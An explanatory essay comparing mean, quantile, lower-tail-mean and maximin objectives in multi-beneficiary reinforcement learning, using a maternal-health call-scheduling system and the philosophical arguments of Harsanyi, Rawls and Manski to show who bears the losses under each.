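# Mean and quantile objectives in reinforcement learning, and who bears the losses

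## What a mean and a quantile objective measure

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for what follows, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. When one system serves many people, its designers need a rule for combining their welfare into the single number that the system maximises. The usual rule is to take the average. But an average can rise while some people fare badly, so the median or another quantile is an obvious alternative.

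The choice comes up in practice in a telephone service for mothers in India. ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit, sends automated voice messages about pregnancy and infant care to women, roughly 90% of whom live below the World Bank's international poverty line. About 22% of the women drop out within three months. A call from a health worker can keep a mother listening, but there are far more mothers than the workers can call. *IRL for Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications in Maternal and Child Health* (2024) analyses a 2021 deployment in which ARMMAN had 71 calls per round for 2,127 eligible mothers, or about one for every thirty. From April 2022, a system called SAHELI, which uses the same kind of decision model as reinforcement learning, drew up the weekly call list. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 350,000 mothers benefited.

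SAHELI assigns a reward of 1 for each week in which a mother listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds, and 0 otherwise. Its objective is the expected total of these rewards over all the mothers, with later weeks counting for less. The system estimates how likely each mother is to keep listening with and without a call. It then uses these estimates to compute her index, which is the smallest bonus for leaving her uncalled that would make calling and not calling equally good. The mothers with the highest indices get the week's calls. Verma and colleagues report that in a trial with 9,000 mothers, one version of the method cut the cumulative drop in listening by 31% compared with making no calls.

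That total does not depend on which mothers listen. *Equitable Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Killian, Jain and colleagues, 2023) points out that under such an objective, a person who would benefit from help may never get any if the model rates them as slightly less efficient to help than others. Its example is a diabetes programme that has a few expensive blood-sugar monitors to send out each month. Patients who are good with technology improve quickly with a monitor, a less tech-savvy group improves more slowly, and a self-motivated group improves with or without one. Maximising the total sends the monitors to the tech-savvy patients, and the slower group goes without.

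Whether a policy harms anyone depends on the baseline, the policy or state of affairs against which we measure gains and losses. A mother whom SAHELI never picks for a call is no worse off than if nobody got one, but she is worse off than if the calls were shared equally.

### From one reward to a list of utilities

A policy is the rule by which the system chooses its actions. In the standard formalism, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) sets out, a policy gives each available action a probability in every state of the world. The return is the total reward from one run of the policy, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. If the reward is 1 for each week a mother listens, and she listens in the first and third of three weeks, the return is 1 + 0 + γ², which is 1.81 if γ is 0.9. Because of chance, the same policy gives different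 returns on different runs. The standard goal is to maximize the expected return, which is the average over all possible runs, each weighted by its probability.

With n people there are n reward functions but still only one policy. Person i's utility under policy π is then

uᵢ(π) = E[ rᵢ(0) + γ rᵢ(1) + γ² rᵢ(2) + … ]

where rᵢ(t) is the reward to person i at step t and E stands for the expected value. Cousins, Asadi and colleagues (2024), in *On Welfare-Centric Fair Reinforcement Learning*, use this definition and speak of "beneficiaries", to keep the people whom a system affects apart from the agent that acts. Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, do the same for runs of a fixed length, without the discount. Either way a policy produces a list of n utilities, u₁ to uₙ, and a social welfare function turns that list into one number by which to rank policies.

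The same structure fits reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training language models. People compare pairs of outputs, a reward model learns from the comparisons to score outputs, and the language model then trains on those scores. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) learns a separate reward for each party, then combines the parties' expected values with a welfare function. The paper treats learning what people prefer as a statistical task and choosing the welfare function as a normative one. More preference data helps with the statistical task but does not determine how much one party's loss should weigh against another's gain.

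### Spread by chance and spread across people

Such a list reflects two kinds of spread, which are easy to confuse. The first comes from chance, since the same mother under the same policy may keep listening in one run of events and drop out in another. Most reinforcement learning uses only the expected return, whereas Bellemare, Dabney and Rowland (2023), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, work with the whole distribution of returns. The second kind of spread is between people, some of whom have higher expected returns than others. Manski and Mullahy (2026), in *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?*, observe that the mathematics is similar in both cases, with the people in a population taking the place of decision theory's possible states of nature, but they call the difference in substance profound.

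The mean objective merges the two. Write Gᵢ for person i's return in a single run. Then

(1/n) Σᵢ E[Gᵢ] = E[ (1/n) Σᵢ Gᵢ ]

The left side averages each person's returns over chance, then averages the results across people. The right side averages across people within each run, then averages over chance. The two sides are equal because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, even when people's returns depend on one another.

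Suppose every run leaves one of three people with 0 and the other two with 9. A "fixed" policy always makes the same person the loser, while a "lottery" policy picks the loser by a fair draw in each run. The mean is 6 under both policies. The three people's expected returns are (0, 9, 9) under the fixed policy, with a median of 9, and (6, 6, 6) under the lottery, with a median of 6. Within any single run, the median is 9 under either policy.

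One also cannot calculate a quantile in stages, as one can a mean. In health economics, Manski and Mullahy note that analysts can find a treatment's mean benefit by averaging people's valuations of each state of health, then averaging over the states that the treatment produces. For quantiles there is "no corresponding law of iterated quantiles". Take nine people in three groups, with utilities (0, 0, 9), (0, 0, 9) and (9, 9, 9). The group means are 3, 3 and 9, and their mean is 5, which is also the mean of all nine people. The group medians are 0, 0 and 9, and their median is 0, but the median of all nine people is 9.

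Work on fairness in reinforcement learning differs on whether to take expectations before or after applying the welfare function. Cousins and colleagues apply the welfare function to people's expected returns, while *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) maximises the expected value of welfare. The two approaches give the same result for a mean but generally not for a quantile. A designer who uses a quantile therefore has to specify which distribution it describes, and there are at least three ways of combining people and chance. In the definitions that follow, a person's utility is their expected return, and the quantile describes the distribution of utilities across people.

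### Four objectives

The n utilities, sorted from lowest to highest, are s₁ ≤ s₂ ≤ … ≤ sₙ. Each of the four objectives is a weighted sum of these values, and the objectives differ only in their weights.

| Objective | Number to maximise | Weight on the sorted list |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n | 1/n on every rank |
| τ-quantile | Q(τ) = the lowest x such that at least a share τ of people have utility ≤ x | all on rank τn, rounded up |
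| Lower-tail mean | L(α) = (1/α) ∫₀^α Q(p) dp | equal on the lowest share α, none above it |
| Maximin | s₁ | all on the lowest rank |

For a population of fixed size, maximising the mean is equivalent to maximising the total, so SAHELI's sum over mothers is a mean objective. The median is Q(0.5). In a population of 100, it is the utility of the 50th person from the bottom, and Q(0.05) is the utility of the 5th. Social choice theorists call the quantile rule "positional dictatorship" because the utility of the person at the chosen rank alone determines the score. As τ approaches zero, the quantile becomes the minimum, and Manski and Mullahy place at that limit the philosopher John Rawls's rule of judging a society by its worst-off member.

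The lower-tail mean comes from finance. In *Expected Shortfall*, Acerbi and Tasche (2001) derive a formula for a portfolio's average loss in the worst share α of cases. It is the formula in the table with the sign reversed, because they count losses as positive. When the spread comes from chance, as it does for a portfolio, the lower-tail mean is usually called expected shortfall or CVaR (conditional value at risk). The formula is more complicated than an average of all cases at or below the α-quantile because, as Acerbi and Tasche show, that average includes more than the share α when many cases tie at the quantile.

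Killian and colleagues give an example of how far maximin can depart from the mean. Two groups share two units of budget. With b units, the first group has a utility of 2b + 1 and the second has 4(b + 1). Maximising the total gives both units to the second group, which gains more from each unit, for utilities of 1 and 12. Maximin gives both units to the first group, for utilities of 5 and 4. This raises the lowest utility from 1 to 4 but lowers the total from 13 to 9.

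Cousins and colleagues also discuss a wider family, generalised Gini welfare, as do Mandal and Gan. Its weights sum to one and never increase from the lowest rank to the highest. The family includes the mean, the lower-tail mean and maximin, but not the median, because the median puts all its weight on one person in the middle and none on anyone below.

Quantile objectives are less common in this literature, but *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) lists "max-median" as one way to combine several reward functions and says it is probably more robust to outliers than the average. This median is taken across reward functions, so it is a median across people only if each function represents one person. "Quantilizers" are a different idea despite the name. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed them, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015)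 summarises the proposal. A quantilizer picks an action at random from the best few per cent of a distribution of actions, which limits how hard a system optimises but does not affect how it weighs one person against another.

### One hundred people under four policies

Suppose 100 people all start at a utility of 10, and there are four possible policies. The results of each policy are certain, so they vary only from person to person.

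| Policy | Result | Mean | Median | 0.05-quantile | Mean of worst-off fifth | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 people at 12, 10 at 0 | 10.8 | 12 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| B | 90 people at 11, 10 at −5 | 9.4 | 11 | −5 | 3 | −5 |
| C | 1 person at 1,010, 99 at 5 | 15.05 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| D | everyone at 10.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 |

The change in the mean from the starting point is total gains minus total losses, divided by the 100 people. Under policy A, gains of 180 and losses of 100 raise the mean by 0.8. Under B, gains of 90 and losses of 150 lower it by 0.6. Under C, one person gains 1,000 and the other 99 lose 495 in total, so the mean rises by 5.05.

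Policy A also shows the problem with ties. Its worst-off fifth is 20 people, ten at 0 and ten at 12, who average 6. But the 0.2-quantile is 12, so the simpler method of averaging everyone at or below the quantile includes all 100 people and gives 10.8.

These figures count each person as one entry in the list. In Cousins et al. and Killian et al., each entry often represents a group instead. If A's 90 winners and 10 losers are counted as two groups of equal weight, the mean drops from 10.8 to 6 and the median, as defined above, drops from 12 to 0.

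With persons as the unit, the objectives rank the policies from best to worst as follows:

- Mean: C, A, D, B.
- Median: A, B, D, C.
- 0.05-quantile and maximin: D, C, A, B.
- Mean of the worst-off fifth: D, A, C, B.

Leaving everyone at 10 is also an option. It ranks above only B on the mean and only C on the median. It ranks above every option except D on the 0.05-quantile, the mean of the worst-off fifth, and maximin.

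A change sacrifices a minority if it makes fewer than half of the people worse off than the baseline for the benefit of others. With the starting point of 10 as the baseline, A and B each sacrifice a minority of ten people. C does not, because it makes nearly everyone (99 people) worse off, and D does not, because it makes nobody worse off.

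## The case for maximising the mean

Policy A has a higher mean than leaving everyone at 10, even though it takes ten people down to 0. Defenders of the mean accept this result because, they argue, any rule that avoids it must give up a principle that is harder to reject. The economist John Harsanyi developed the strongest version of this argument in papers published in 1953 and 1955. The later paper, *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, begins by conceding that the old idea of social welfare as a sum of measurable utilities had not withstood criticism from economists. Harsanyi instead derived the sum from premises about choice under risk.

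### The impartial observer

If a poor man recommends a distribution of income that favours the poor, nobody can tell whether he is being fair or looking after himself. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, use this case to introduce Harsanyi's first argument. Suppose the man has to make his recommendation without knowing his own income, tastes or place in society. His interests can no longer bias him. Harsanyi's theorem about such an observer has three premises:

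- **Expected utility.** The observer ranks gambles by expected utility, which is the utility of each outcome multiplied by its probability and then summed. Anyone whose preferences obey the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern ranks gambles in this way.
- **Equal chances.** To judge a policy, the observer imagines a 1/n chance of living as each of the n people, with that person's tastes as well as their circumstances.
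- **Acceptance.** When the observer imagines being a particular person, he ranks the options as that person does.

The observer therefore ranks policies by the mean, (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)/n. Policy A gives him a 90% chance of 12 and a 10% chance of 0. The mean is 10.8, so he prefers Policy A to a guaranteed 10.

Rawls put his choosers behind a similar "veil of ignorance" and concluded that they would pick maximin. He denied that not knowing who one will be amounts to an equal chance of being anyone, and he also rejected expected utility here. Mongin and Pivato point out that a critic need not reject as much. If observers may hold whatever probabilities seem right to them, they will weight people differently, and each will have a different welfare function. Justifying equal weights then requires a separate moral premise, which the assumption of ignorance was meant to avoid.

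### The aggregation theorem

Harsanyi's second argument does without the observer. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states its premises in terms of what is better or worse, for each person and overall:

- The ranking of gambles by how good they are for each person obeys the axioms of expected utility.
- The ranking of gambles by how good they are overall obeys the same axioms.
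- If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall. Economists call this the ex ante Pareto principle, "ex ante" because it applies before anyone knows how the gamble turns out.

Overall value therefore equals a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ, up to a constant, with a positive weight on each person.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, show where the addition comes from. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and neither likes coconuts. In one coin toss, heads gives both of them the fruit they like and tails gives both a coconut. In another, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob a coconut, while tails gives Bob his strawberry and Ann a coconut. Each person has an even chance of a good result in either toss, so by the Pareto principle the two tosses are equally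 good. Write W for overall value. Since W follows expected utility,

½ W(both) + ½ W(neither) = ½ W(Ann only) + ½ W(Bob only)

If we set W(neither) to 0, then W(both) = W(Ann only) + W(Bob only). The value of benefiting both people is the sum of the values of benefiting each, with no adjustment for how evenly the benefits are distributed.

The weights can still differ. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk make them equal by adding a principle of impartiality, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. With equal weights and a fixed population, maximising the sum is the same as maximising the mean. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that if the overall ranking violates the Pareto principle only slightly, it stays close to a weighted sum.

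So anyone who prefers another rule has to say which premise is false, and one candidate is the second. Many people think it is better to pick a loser by a fair draw than to have a fixed one, but the mean does not distinguish the two. The axioms imply that if it is equally good for any of several people to be the loser, then a lottery over who loses is exactly as good as naming one. Peter Diamond raised this objection in 1967, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk cite him among those who would drop independence, the axiom responsible.

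Another problem arises when people can assign different probabilities to the same events. Mongin and Pivato set out a theorem for this case. If two people's utilities differ, the premises can all hold only if their probabilities are identical. A learning system usually avoids the contradiction because its designers evaluate everyone's returns with a single model of the world. But a policy can then count as good for someone who would have rejected it based on their own beliefs.

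The longest dispute about Harsanyi's theorem is over what its sum of utilities measures. The utilities come from choices between gambles, and the economist Amartya Sen objected that such numbers need not measure well-being. For example, if the utility of a level of well-being w is √w, two people at 5 have a higher sum of utilities than one at 10 and one at 0, although total well-being is the same. So Harsanyi's premises are compatible with giving priority to the badly off. Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that "well-being" had no definite numerical scale before decision theory supplied one, so he was making a vague word precise rather than confusing two quantities.

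This matters for reinforcement learning because designers often choose a reward that is easy to record. Harsanyi's argument supports averaging SAHELI's counts of weeks listened only if, for each mother, ten weeks for certain is as good as an even chance of twenty weeks or none. If the first few messages matter most, the quantity to average is a function of the count that flattens as the count rises.

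### What the mean has in practice

In a population of n people, raising any one person's utility by d raises the mean by d/n. Every individual gain or loss therefore changes the mean, though it can leave a quantile unchanged.

The mean is also the easiest objective to optimise. Averaging first over people or first over chance gives the same answer, so designers can average everyone's rewards at each step and run any standard algorithm on the result. Most other welfare functions do not allow this. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of an assistant that buys desserts for a household. To treat everyone fairly, it must consider who got their favourite last week, so the best action depends on the history as well as the current state. The usual equations for finding a best policy state by state then fail. For expected Nash welfare, a popular alternative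 to the mean, the paper proves that no efficient algorithm can come arbitrarily close to the optimum in every case, even in deterministic environments (given standard assumptions in complexity theory).

### The break-even point

The charge against the mean can be stated exactly. If a share p of the population loses L each and everyone else gains G each, the mean changes by (1 − p)G − pL. It rises whenever

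L/G < (1 − p)/p

For the mean to rise when half the population loses, each loss must be smaller than each gain. When a tenth loses, each loss can be almost 9 times as large as each gain, and when one person in a hundred loses, almost 99 times. Under policy A, each loser loses 10 and each winner gains 2, a ratio of 5, and the mean rises. Under policy B, the ratio is 15 and the mean falls.

The smaller the minority, the more each member can lose. An upper limit on utility does little to limit these losses, because the gains can be tiny. If everyone in a group of a hundred starts at 10, one person can fall to 0 and the mean still rises if each of the others gains 0.11.

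A defender can fairly reply that L and G are utilities, not sums of money. If losing a home is a catastrophe, L already reflects that, and it takes a great deal of benefit to outweigh it. But the reply assumes the utilities are accurate, and it does not explain why benefits to other people should make up for the loss at all.

### Separate persons and the utility monster

Rawls objects that this balancing makes sense within one life but not across several. *The Separateness of Persons Objection* illustrates this with a visit to the dentist. Pain now is worth accepting to prevent worse pain later because the same person bears the pain and gets the benefit. Under policy A, none of the ninety people's gains reach the ten who fall to 0. Rawls concluded that "Utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons." In a passage quoted in *sacrifice and separate persons* (2005),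 the philosopher Robert Nozick similarly argues that using someone for another's benefit fails to respect the fact that he is a separate person.

The utilitarian R. M. Hare, whom the same post quotes, answered that equal concern for everyone just means giving equal weight to everyone's interests. Hirose (2013), in *Aggregation and the Separateness of Persons*, also rejects the claim that adding up benefits across people ignores their separateness. Hare's answer shows that the mean favours no one, but it leaves open whether a policy must be justifiable to each person who loses by it or only to an impartial judge. Harsanyi's observer faces a 10% chance of 0 and a 90% chance of 12 and can reasonably find that gamble attractive, but the ten people who actually lose get 0.

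Nozick's other objection, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), is the "utility monster", an imaginary being who always gains more from other people's sacrifices than they lose. The one big winner under policy C is such a being, and C would still have a higher mean than the starting point even if the other 99 people fell to 0. Maximising the mean can therefore sacrifice a majority as well as a minority.

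In a learning system, a difference in units is enough to create a utility monster. If designers record one group's rewards on a scale a hundred times larger than everyone else's, maximising the mean will favour that group as if its members felt everything a hundred times more strongly.

### Do the losses even out?

A natural defence of maximising the mean is that many decisions affect each person. Someone who loses from one decision will gain from another, so if every decision raises the mean, everyone gains overall.

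Suppose policy A's gains and losses apply to each of 100 decisions, and the effects add up. If ten people are chosen at random to lose each time, each person's expected total gain is 100 × 0.8 = 80. About 26% of people are behind after ten decisions, but only about 2% are after all 100. If the same ten people lose every time, they lose 1,000 each while the other ninety gain 200 each. The average gain is still 80, so the mean objective gives a designer no reason to prefer spreading the losses.

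The defence can fail even for a person who doesn't lose every time. Someone who loses in a share q of the decisions comes out ahead only if (1 − q)G > qL, that is, if q is below G/(G + L). With policy A's numbers, the limit is one decision in six. A person who loses somewhat more often than the average of one in ten can therefore keep falling behind indefinitely.

Rare, large losses also take a long time to average out, even when they fall at random. Suppose each decision causes one person in a hundred to lose 50 times what each of the others gains. After 50 such decisions, about 39% of people have lost at least once, and a single loss is enough to leave them with a net loss.

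The same people are likely to keep losing under a learned policy. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* describes an imaginary delivery company whose system maximises completed deliveries. The system favours dense clusters of addresses, where deliveries are easy. Standard methods learn a policy that always acts the same way in the same situation, so the same customers wait day after day. When the engineers increase the reward for the neglected places, other places suffer. The diabetes programme described by Killian and colleagues has the same pattern, since patients who are slow with technology this month will probably be slow next month.

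A chatbot can do this to people with unusual tastes. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) models a system that has to guess whatever a user leaves unsaid. Users fall into two clusters with opposite preferences, though individuals sometimes differ from their cluster. The system can ask questions, but each question lowers the user's utility by as much as one correct guess raises it. A user's utility is therefore the number of features the system gets right without asking.

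Suppose there are ten features, 80% of users belong to the larger cluster, and each user has a 10% chance of differing from their cluster on any one feature. If the system asks nothing and always guesses the larger cluster's taste, users in that cluster get 9 on average and the rest get 1, for a mean of 7.4. If it asks one question and follows the answer, both clusters get 7.38 on average. Asking nothing raises the mean by 0.02, but the fifth of users in the smaller cluster get 6.38 less on average each time they make a request.

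### Averaging a concave function

The more promising reply is to account for the badly off by applying a concave function, such as the square root, to each person's utility before averaging. A concave function rises ever more slowly, so one extra unit adds more for a person at 2 than for a person at 20. Under policy A, the average square root of utility is 0.9 × √12 + 0.1 × √0, or about 3.12. At the starting point it is √10, or about 3.16. Maximising the average square root therefore leaves everyone at 10, whereas maximising mean utility favours policy A.

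The square root belongs to a family called power means. For positive utilities and an exponent ρ of at most 1, the power mean is

M(ρ) = [ (u₁^ρ + u₂^ρ + … + uₙ^ρ) / n ]^(1/ρ)

At ρ = 1, the power mean is the ordinary mean, which this literature calls utilitarian welfare. The formula is undefined at ρ = 0, but its limit there is the geometric mean, (u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ)^(1/n), called Nash welfare after John Nash's work on bargaining. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, the power mean approaches the lowest utility, which gives maximin. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) notes that this is the only family to satisfy several standard conditions, including symmetry between people and independence of the scale of measurement.

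The table gives the scores for the earlier example. It omits policy B because the square root of −5 is not a real number.

| Option | ρ = 1 (mean) | ρ = ½ (square root) | ρ = 0 (Nash) | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone stays at 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A: 90 at 12, 10 at 0 | 10.8 | 9.72 | 0 | 0 |
| C: 1 at 1,010, 99 at 5 | 15.05 | 6.41 | 5.27 | 5 |
| D: everyone at 10.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 |

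Setting ρ to ½ or lower makes favouring a utility monster unattractive, but it protects a minority less well. Suppose a hundred people each have 10, and one of them falls to 0. To compensate, each of the others must gain just over 0.10 under the mean and just over 0.20 under the square root. The largest acceptable ratio of that person's loss to each other person's gain therefore drops only from 99 to about 49. Under Nash welfare, no gain can compensate for a fall to 0, but a gain of about 0.24 for each of the others is enough to compensate for a fall to 1.

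The reply also conflicts with Harsanyi's premises if the utilities were already correct. Suppose policy A picks its losers at random, so that everyone has a 90% chance of 12 and a 10% chance of 0. Each person's expected utility is 10.8, so everyone prefers the gamble to a certain 10. If we take square roots of the utilities after the draw, the score is still 9.72 and we reject the policy everyone prefers. If we take square roots of the expected utilities before the draw, the score is 10.8 and we accept it. But we then treat a random draw as better than a fixed list of losers, which violates the independence axiom. Diamond would welcome that result. A defender of Harsanyi would accept a curve only when it corrects a poor measure of how much each outcome matters to the person.

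### Comparable utilities and the choice of curve

Even the plain mean requires a unit of utility to count the same for everyone. Many economists doubt that such comparisons make sense. Harsanyi replied that a rational and impartial person must act as if making them, much as a rational gambler must act as if assigning probabilities. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng defends the comparisons outright and proposes the smallest noticeable increase in happiness as a common unit. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk observe that on this scale, a more sensitive person gains more from the same improvement in income. A mean objective would then favour sensitive people, which brings back a mild form of the utility monster.

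A concave function also requires a meaningful zero. If we add 10 to every utility in the example, the starting point becomes 20, and policy A leaves ninety people at 22 and ten at 10. Everyone's gain or loss is unchanged, and A's lead on the mean is still 0.8. But the square-root score is now 20.6 for A and 20 for the starting point, so A wins.

Nash welfare doesn't require people's utilities to share a unit, though it still needs a zero point for each person. Multiplying one person's utilities by a hundred multiplies the Nash score of every policy by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change. Mandal and Gan prove that, apart from measures that rank policies the same way, it is the only measure that satisfies four axioms. Three of these are that a policy scores higher if it is better for someone and worse for nobody, that people's names do not matter, and that scores change without jumps.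 The mean satisfies these three but fails the fourth, which requires that a comparison of two policies depend only on the ratio between each person's utilities under them. Someone who thinks utilities are comparable has little reason to accept that axiom, because it discards the absolute size of the gains and losses.

Mandal and Gan also find that Nash welfare is hard to learn. Regret, the total shortfall from the best policy during learning, grows exponentially with the number of people under Nash welfare, whereas their bounds for maximin do not depend on that number. Part of this growth comes from the scale they use, because they score policies by the product of everyone's utilities, which itself grows exponentially.

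Someone also has to choose the exponent ρ. In the original example, policy A beats the starting point if ρ is above about 0.58 and loses to it if ρ is below that, and no fact about the hundred people determines which ρ is right. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* offers utilitarian, Nash and egalitarian (maximin) objectives for RLHF, but leaves open which to use, who the parties are and how much weight each gets. In its main example, half the population values three options at 1, ½ and 0, and the other half values them at 0, ½ and 1. All three options have a mean of ½. Nash welfare picks the middle one because each of the others gives half the population a value of 0.

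In *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on the sum of two rewards, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. Before adding the rewards, they doubled any harmlessness score below a threshold and took a logarithm above it. They chose this curve by searching a few settings for the values with the highest average win rate against a model trained on the plain sum. With ties left out, another language model acting as judge preferred the new model's answers 75% of the time for harmlessness and 52% for helpfulness. The two rewards stand for qualities of an answer, not for people, so the experiment shows that a concave transformation works in training but not that it protects anyone in particular. The same search could not settle a conflict between people,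 because the average win rate already gives equal weight to both sides.

Kim and colleagues leave the choice to the people who run the programme. They warn that a small change in the exponent can produce a very different policy, so they compute a short list of policies that covers the whole family. Their algorithm starts at a very low exponent and finds the best policy there. It then raises the exponent until that policy is no longer sure to score at least a chosen fraction of the best possible score, adds a new policy, and continues in this way up to the mean. In a health programme with too few staff to contact everyone, three policies were enough to guarantee 60% of the best score at every exponent. The staff can see how each policy treats people of different ages and levels of education, and pick one without naming an exponent.

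## The case for maximising the median or another quantile

To use a power mean, designers must choose an exponent and a zero point, and changing either can change which policy wins. A quantile requires neither, because it depends only on the order of people's utilities. The economist Charles Manski built a theory of choice on this property in *Ordinal Utility Models of Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Manski, 1986), which he published as an article in 1988. In his theory, one person choosing between gambles fixes a share τ and takes the gamble whose utility has the highest τ-quantile, instead of maximising expected utility.

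Manski also studied the reverse rule, which fixes a level of utility and maximises the chance of exceeding it. In public policy, maximising the share of people above a poverty line resembles this rule, because the income level is fixed. Maximising median income resembles quantile maximisation, because the share of people is fixed at half and the government tries to raise the income level they reach.

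He regarded both expected utility and quantile maximisation as narrow models of rational choice, and did not claim that quantiles were better. He wanted to know whether rational choice under uncertainty requires a cardinal scale, on which the sizes of differences in utility are meaningful, and concluded that it doesn't.

Manski and Mullahy, in work first circulated in 2025, applied quantile maximisation to populations. Their main example is the UK's National Health Service, which uses mean benefit to help decide which new treatments to fund. They write that treating the mean as the only reasonable standard "seems to us indefensible". They leave the choice of quantile to whoever sets the policy, rather than singling out the median.

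### Rescaling utility

Suppose we rescale everyone's utility with a strictly increasing function m, such as squaring when utilities are positive. The share of people whose utility is at most x is also the share whose rescaled utility is at most m(x). The τ-quantile of the rescaled utilities is therefore m(Q(τ)), so the policy with the higher τ-quantile before rescaling still has the higher one afterwards.

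A mean has no such protection. In the table, three people have the utilities shown under policies X and Y.

| Scale | X: Ann, Bob, Carol | Y: Ann, Bob, Carol | Higher mean | Higher median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 6, 7 | 5, 5, 5 | Y | X |
| Everyone's utilities squared | 1, 36, 49 | 25, 25, 25 | X | X |
| Only Bob's divided by ten | 1, 0.6, 7 | 5, 0.5, 5 | Y | Y |

Squaring everyone's utilities reverses the ranking by the mean but not by the median. Dividing only Bob's utilities by ten reverses the ranking by the median, because it changes who is in the middle. So a quantile objective requires a way to compare people's levels of utility, such as whether Bob is better or worse off than Ann, but it does not require a common unit.

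Maximising a quantile also doesn't fully free reinforcement learning from cardinal measurement. Each person's utility is an expected return, and taking an expectation requires a cardinal reward. If SAHELI's designers don't know how quickly the benefit of extra messages tails off, switching to a median across mothers doesn't solve that problem, because they still have to average each mother's possible futures before ranking the mothers.

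Manski and Mullahy propose a way to compare levels of utility between people in health care. They value a course of illness by the number of years in full health that the person would consider equally good, and they assume that a given number of healthy years has the same utility for everyone. Researchers can ask people to choose between a course of illness and a set number of years in full health. If 40% of people think the illness is worth at most three healthy years, and 60% think it is worth at most four, the median value is between three and four. No one has to report how much better one state is than another. The common scale is still a convention, because it assumes that four healthy years are the same level of welfare for a person who loves life and a person who is tired of it.

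The median also has a practical advantage in these surveys. Some people rate very poor health states as worse than death, but the standard survey does not let them go beyond "moderately worse". Analysts commonly estimate the missing values with a model that assumes a normal distribution, and Manski and Mullahy warn that the resulting mean is sensitive to that assumption. The median needs no such model if fewer than half of the respondents give the lowest permitted answer. However, it is then the same whether those respondents find the state slightly worse than death or unbearable, and a health service may well want to know which.

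### Distributions with no mean

Every probability distribution has quantiles, but some have no finite mean. In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and receives 2 units of utility if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Each possible toss adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite. The median is 2, because half of all games end on the first toss. The Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very thick tails, has no mean at all, but its median is at the centre.

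This advantage matters more for models of chance than for populations, because a finite list of utilities always has a mean. However, one entry can still dominate the mean. Under policy C, the single winner has 1,010 of the population's total utility of 1,505, or about two-thirds.

### Lower quantiles and inequality

Designers who maximise a quantile can express aversion to inequality by lowering the quantile level τ, instead of averaging a concave function of utility as they would with a mean objective. The underlying result is Manski's proof that, for gambles, a lower τ means more caution about risk.

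The proof compares two policies by the share of people at or below each level of utility. Suppose this share is smaller under a "narrow" policy than under a "wide" one at every level below some u*, and larger at every level above u*. The narrow policy then has fewer people who are very badly off and fewer who are very well off. If the two shares meet at p*, the narrow policy has the higher τ-quantile for every τ below p*, and the wide policy has the higher one for every τ above p*. So anyone who picks the narrow policy at one value of τ would also pick it, or be indifferent, at any lower value.

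For example, policy D has the higher quantile up to τ = 0.1 (10.5 against 0), and policy A has the higher quantile above that (12 against 10.5). The policies being compared can have different means, whereas the usual comparisons of spread in expected utility theory require equal means.

The argument depends on the two distributions crossing only once, but A and C cross twice. C has the higher quantile up to τ = 0.1 (5 against 0), A has the higher quantile from 0.1 to 0.99 (12 against 5), and C does again above 0.99. Lowering τ from 0.995 to 0.5 therefore changes the choice from C to A, and lowering it further to 0.05 changes it back to C.

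Choosing a low τ also covers less than most people mean by aversion to inequality. At τ = 0.05, the objective has the same value whether everyone above the fifth percentile has equal utility or some have a hundred times more than others. Rostek's *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory* (2010), which gives axioms for the rule, advises against using it where the spread of outcomes matters in itself.

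To see what τ means, suppose you have to describe the utility of a whole population with one number, and you are penalised for each person in proportion to the size of the error. Manski points out that the τ-quantile is the best number to give if overstating someone's utility is penalised (1 − τ)/τ times as heavily as understating it by the same amount. The two errors are penalised equally for the median, while overstating is penalised 19 times as heavily for τ = 0.05.

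### The axioms behind quantiles

Harsanyi argued for the mean from premises that he thought any rational and impartial judge would accept. Quantiles have a comparable foundation. In *Ordinal aggregation and quantiles*, Chambers (2007) asks which rules for combining comparable utilities into one social utility satisfy two conditions. The first, monotonicity, is a mild Pareto condition. The second, ordinal covariance, requires that applying the same increasing function to everyone's utilities changes the social utility by that function too.

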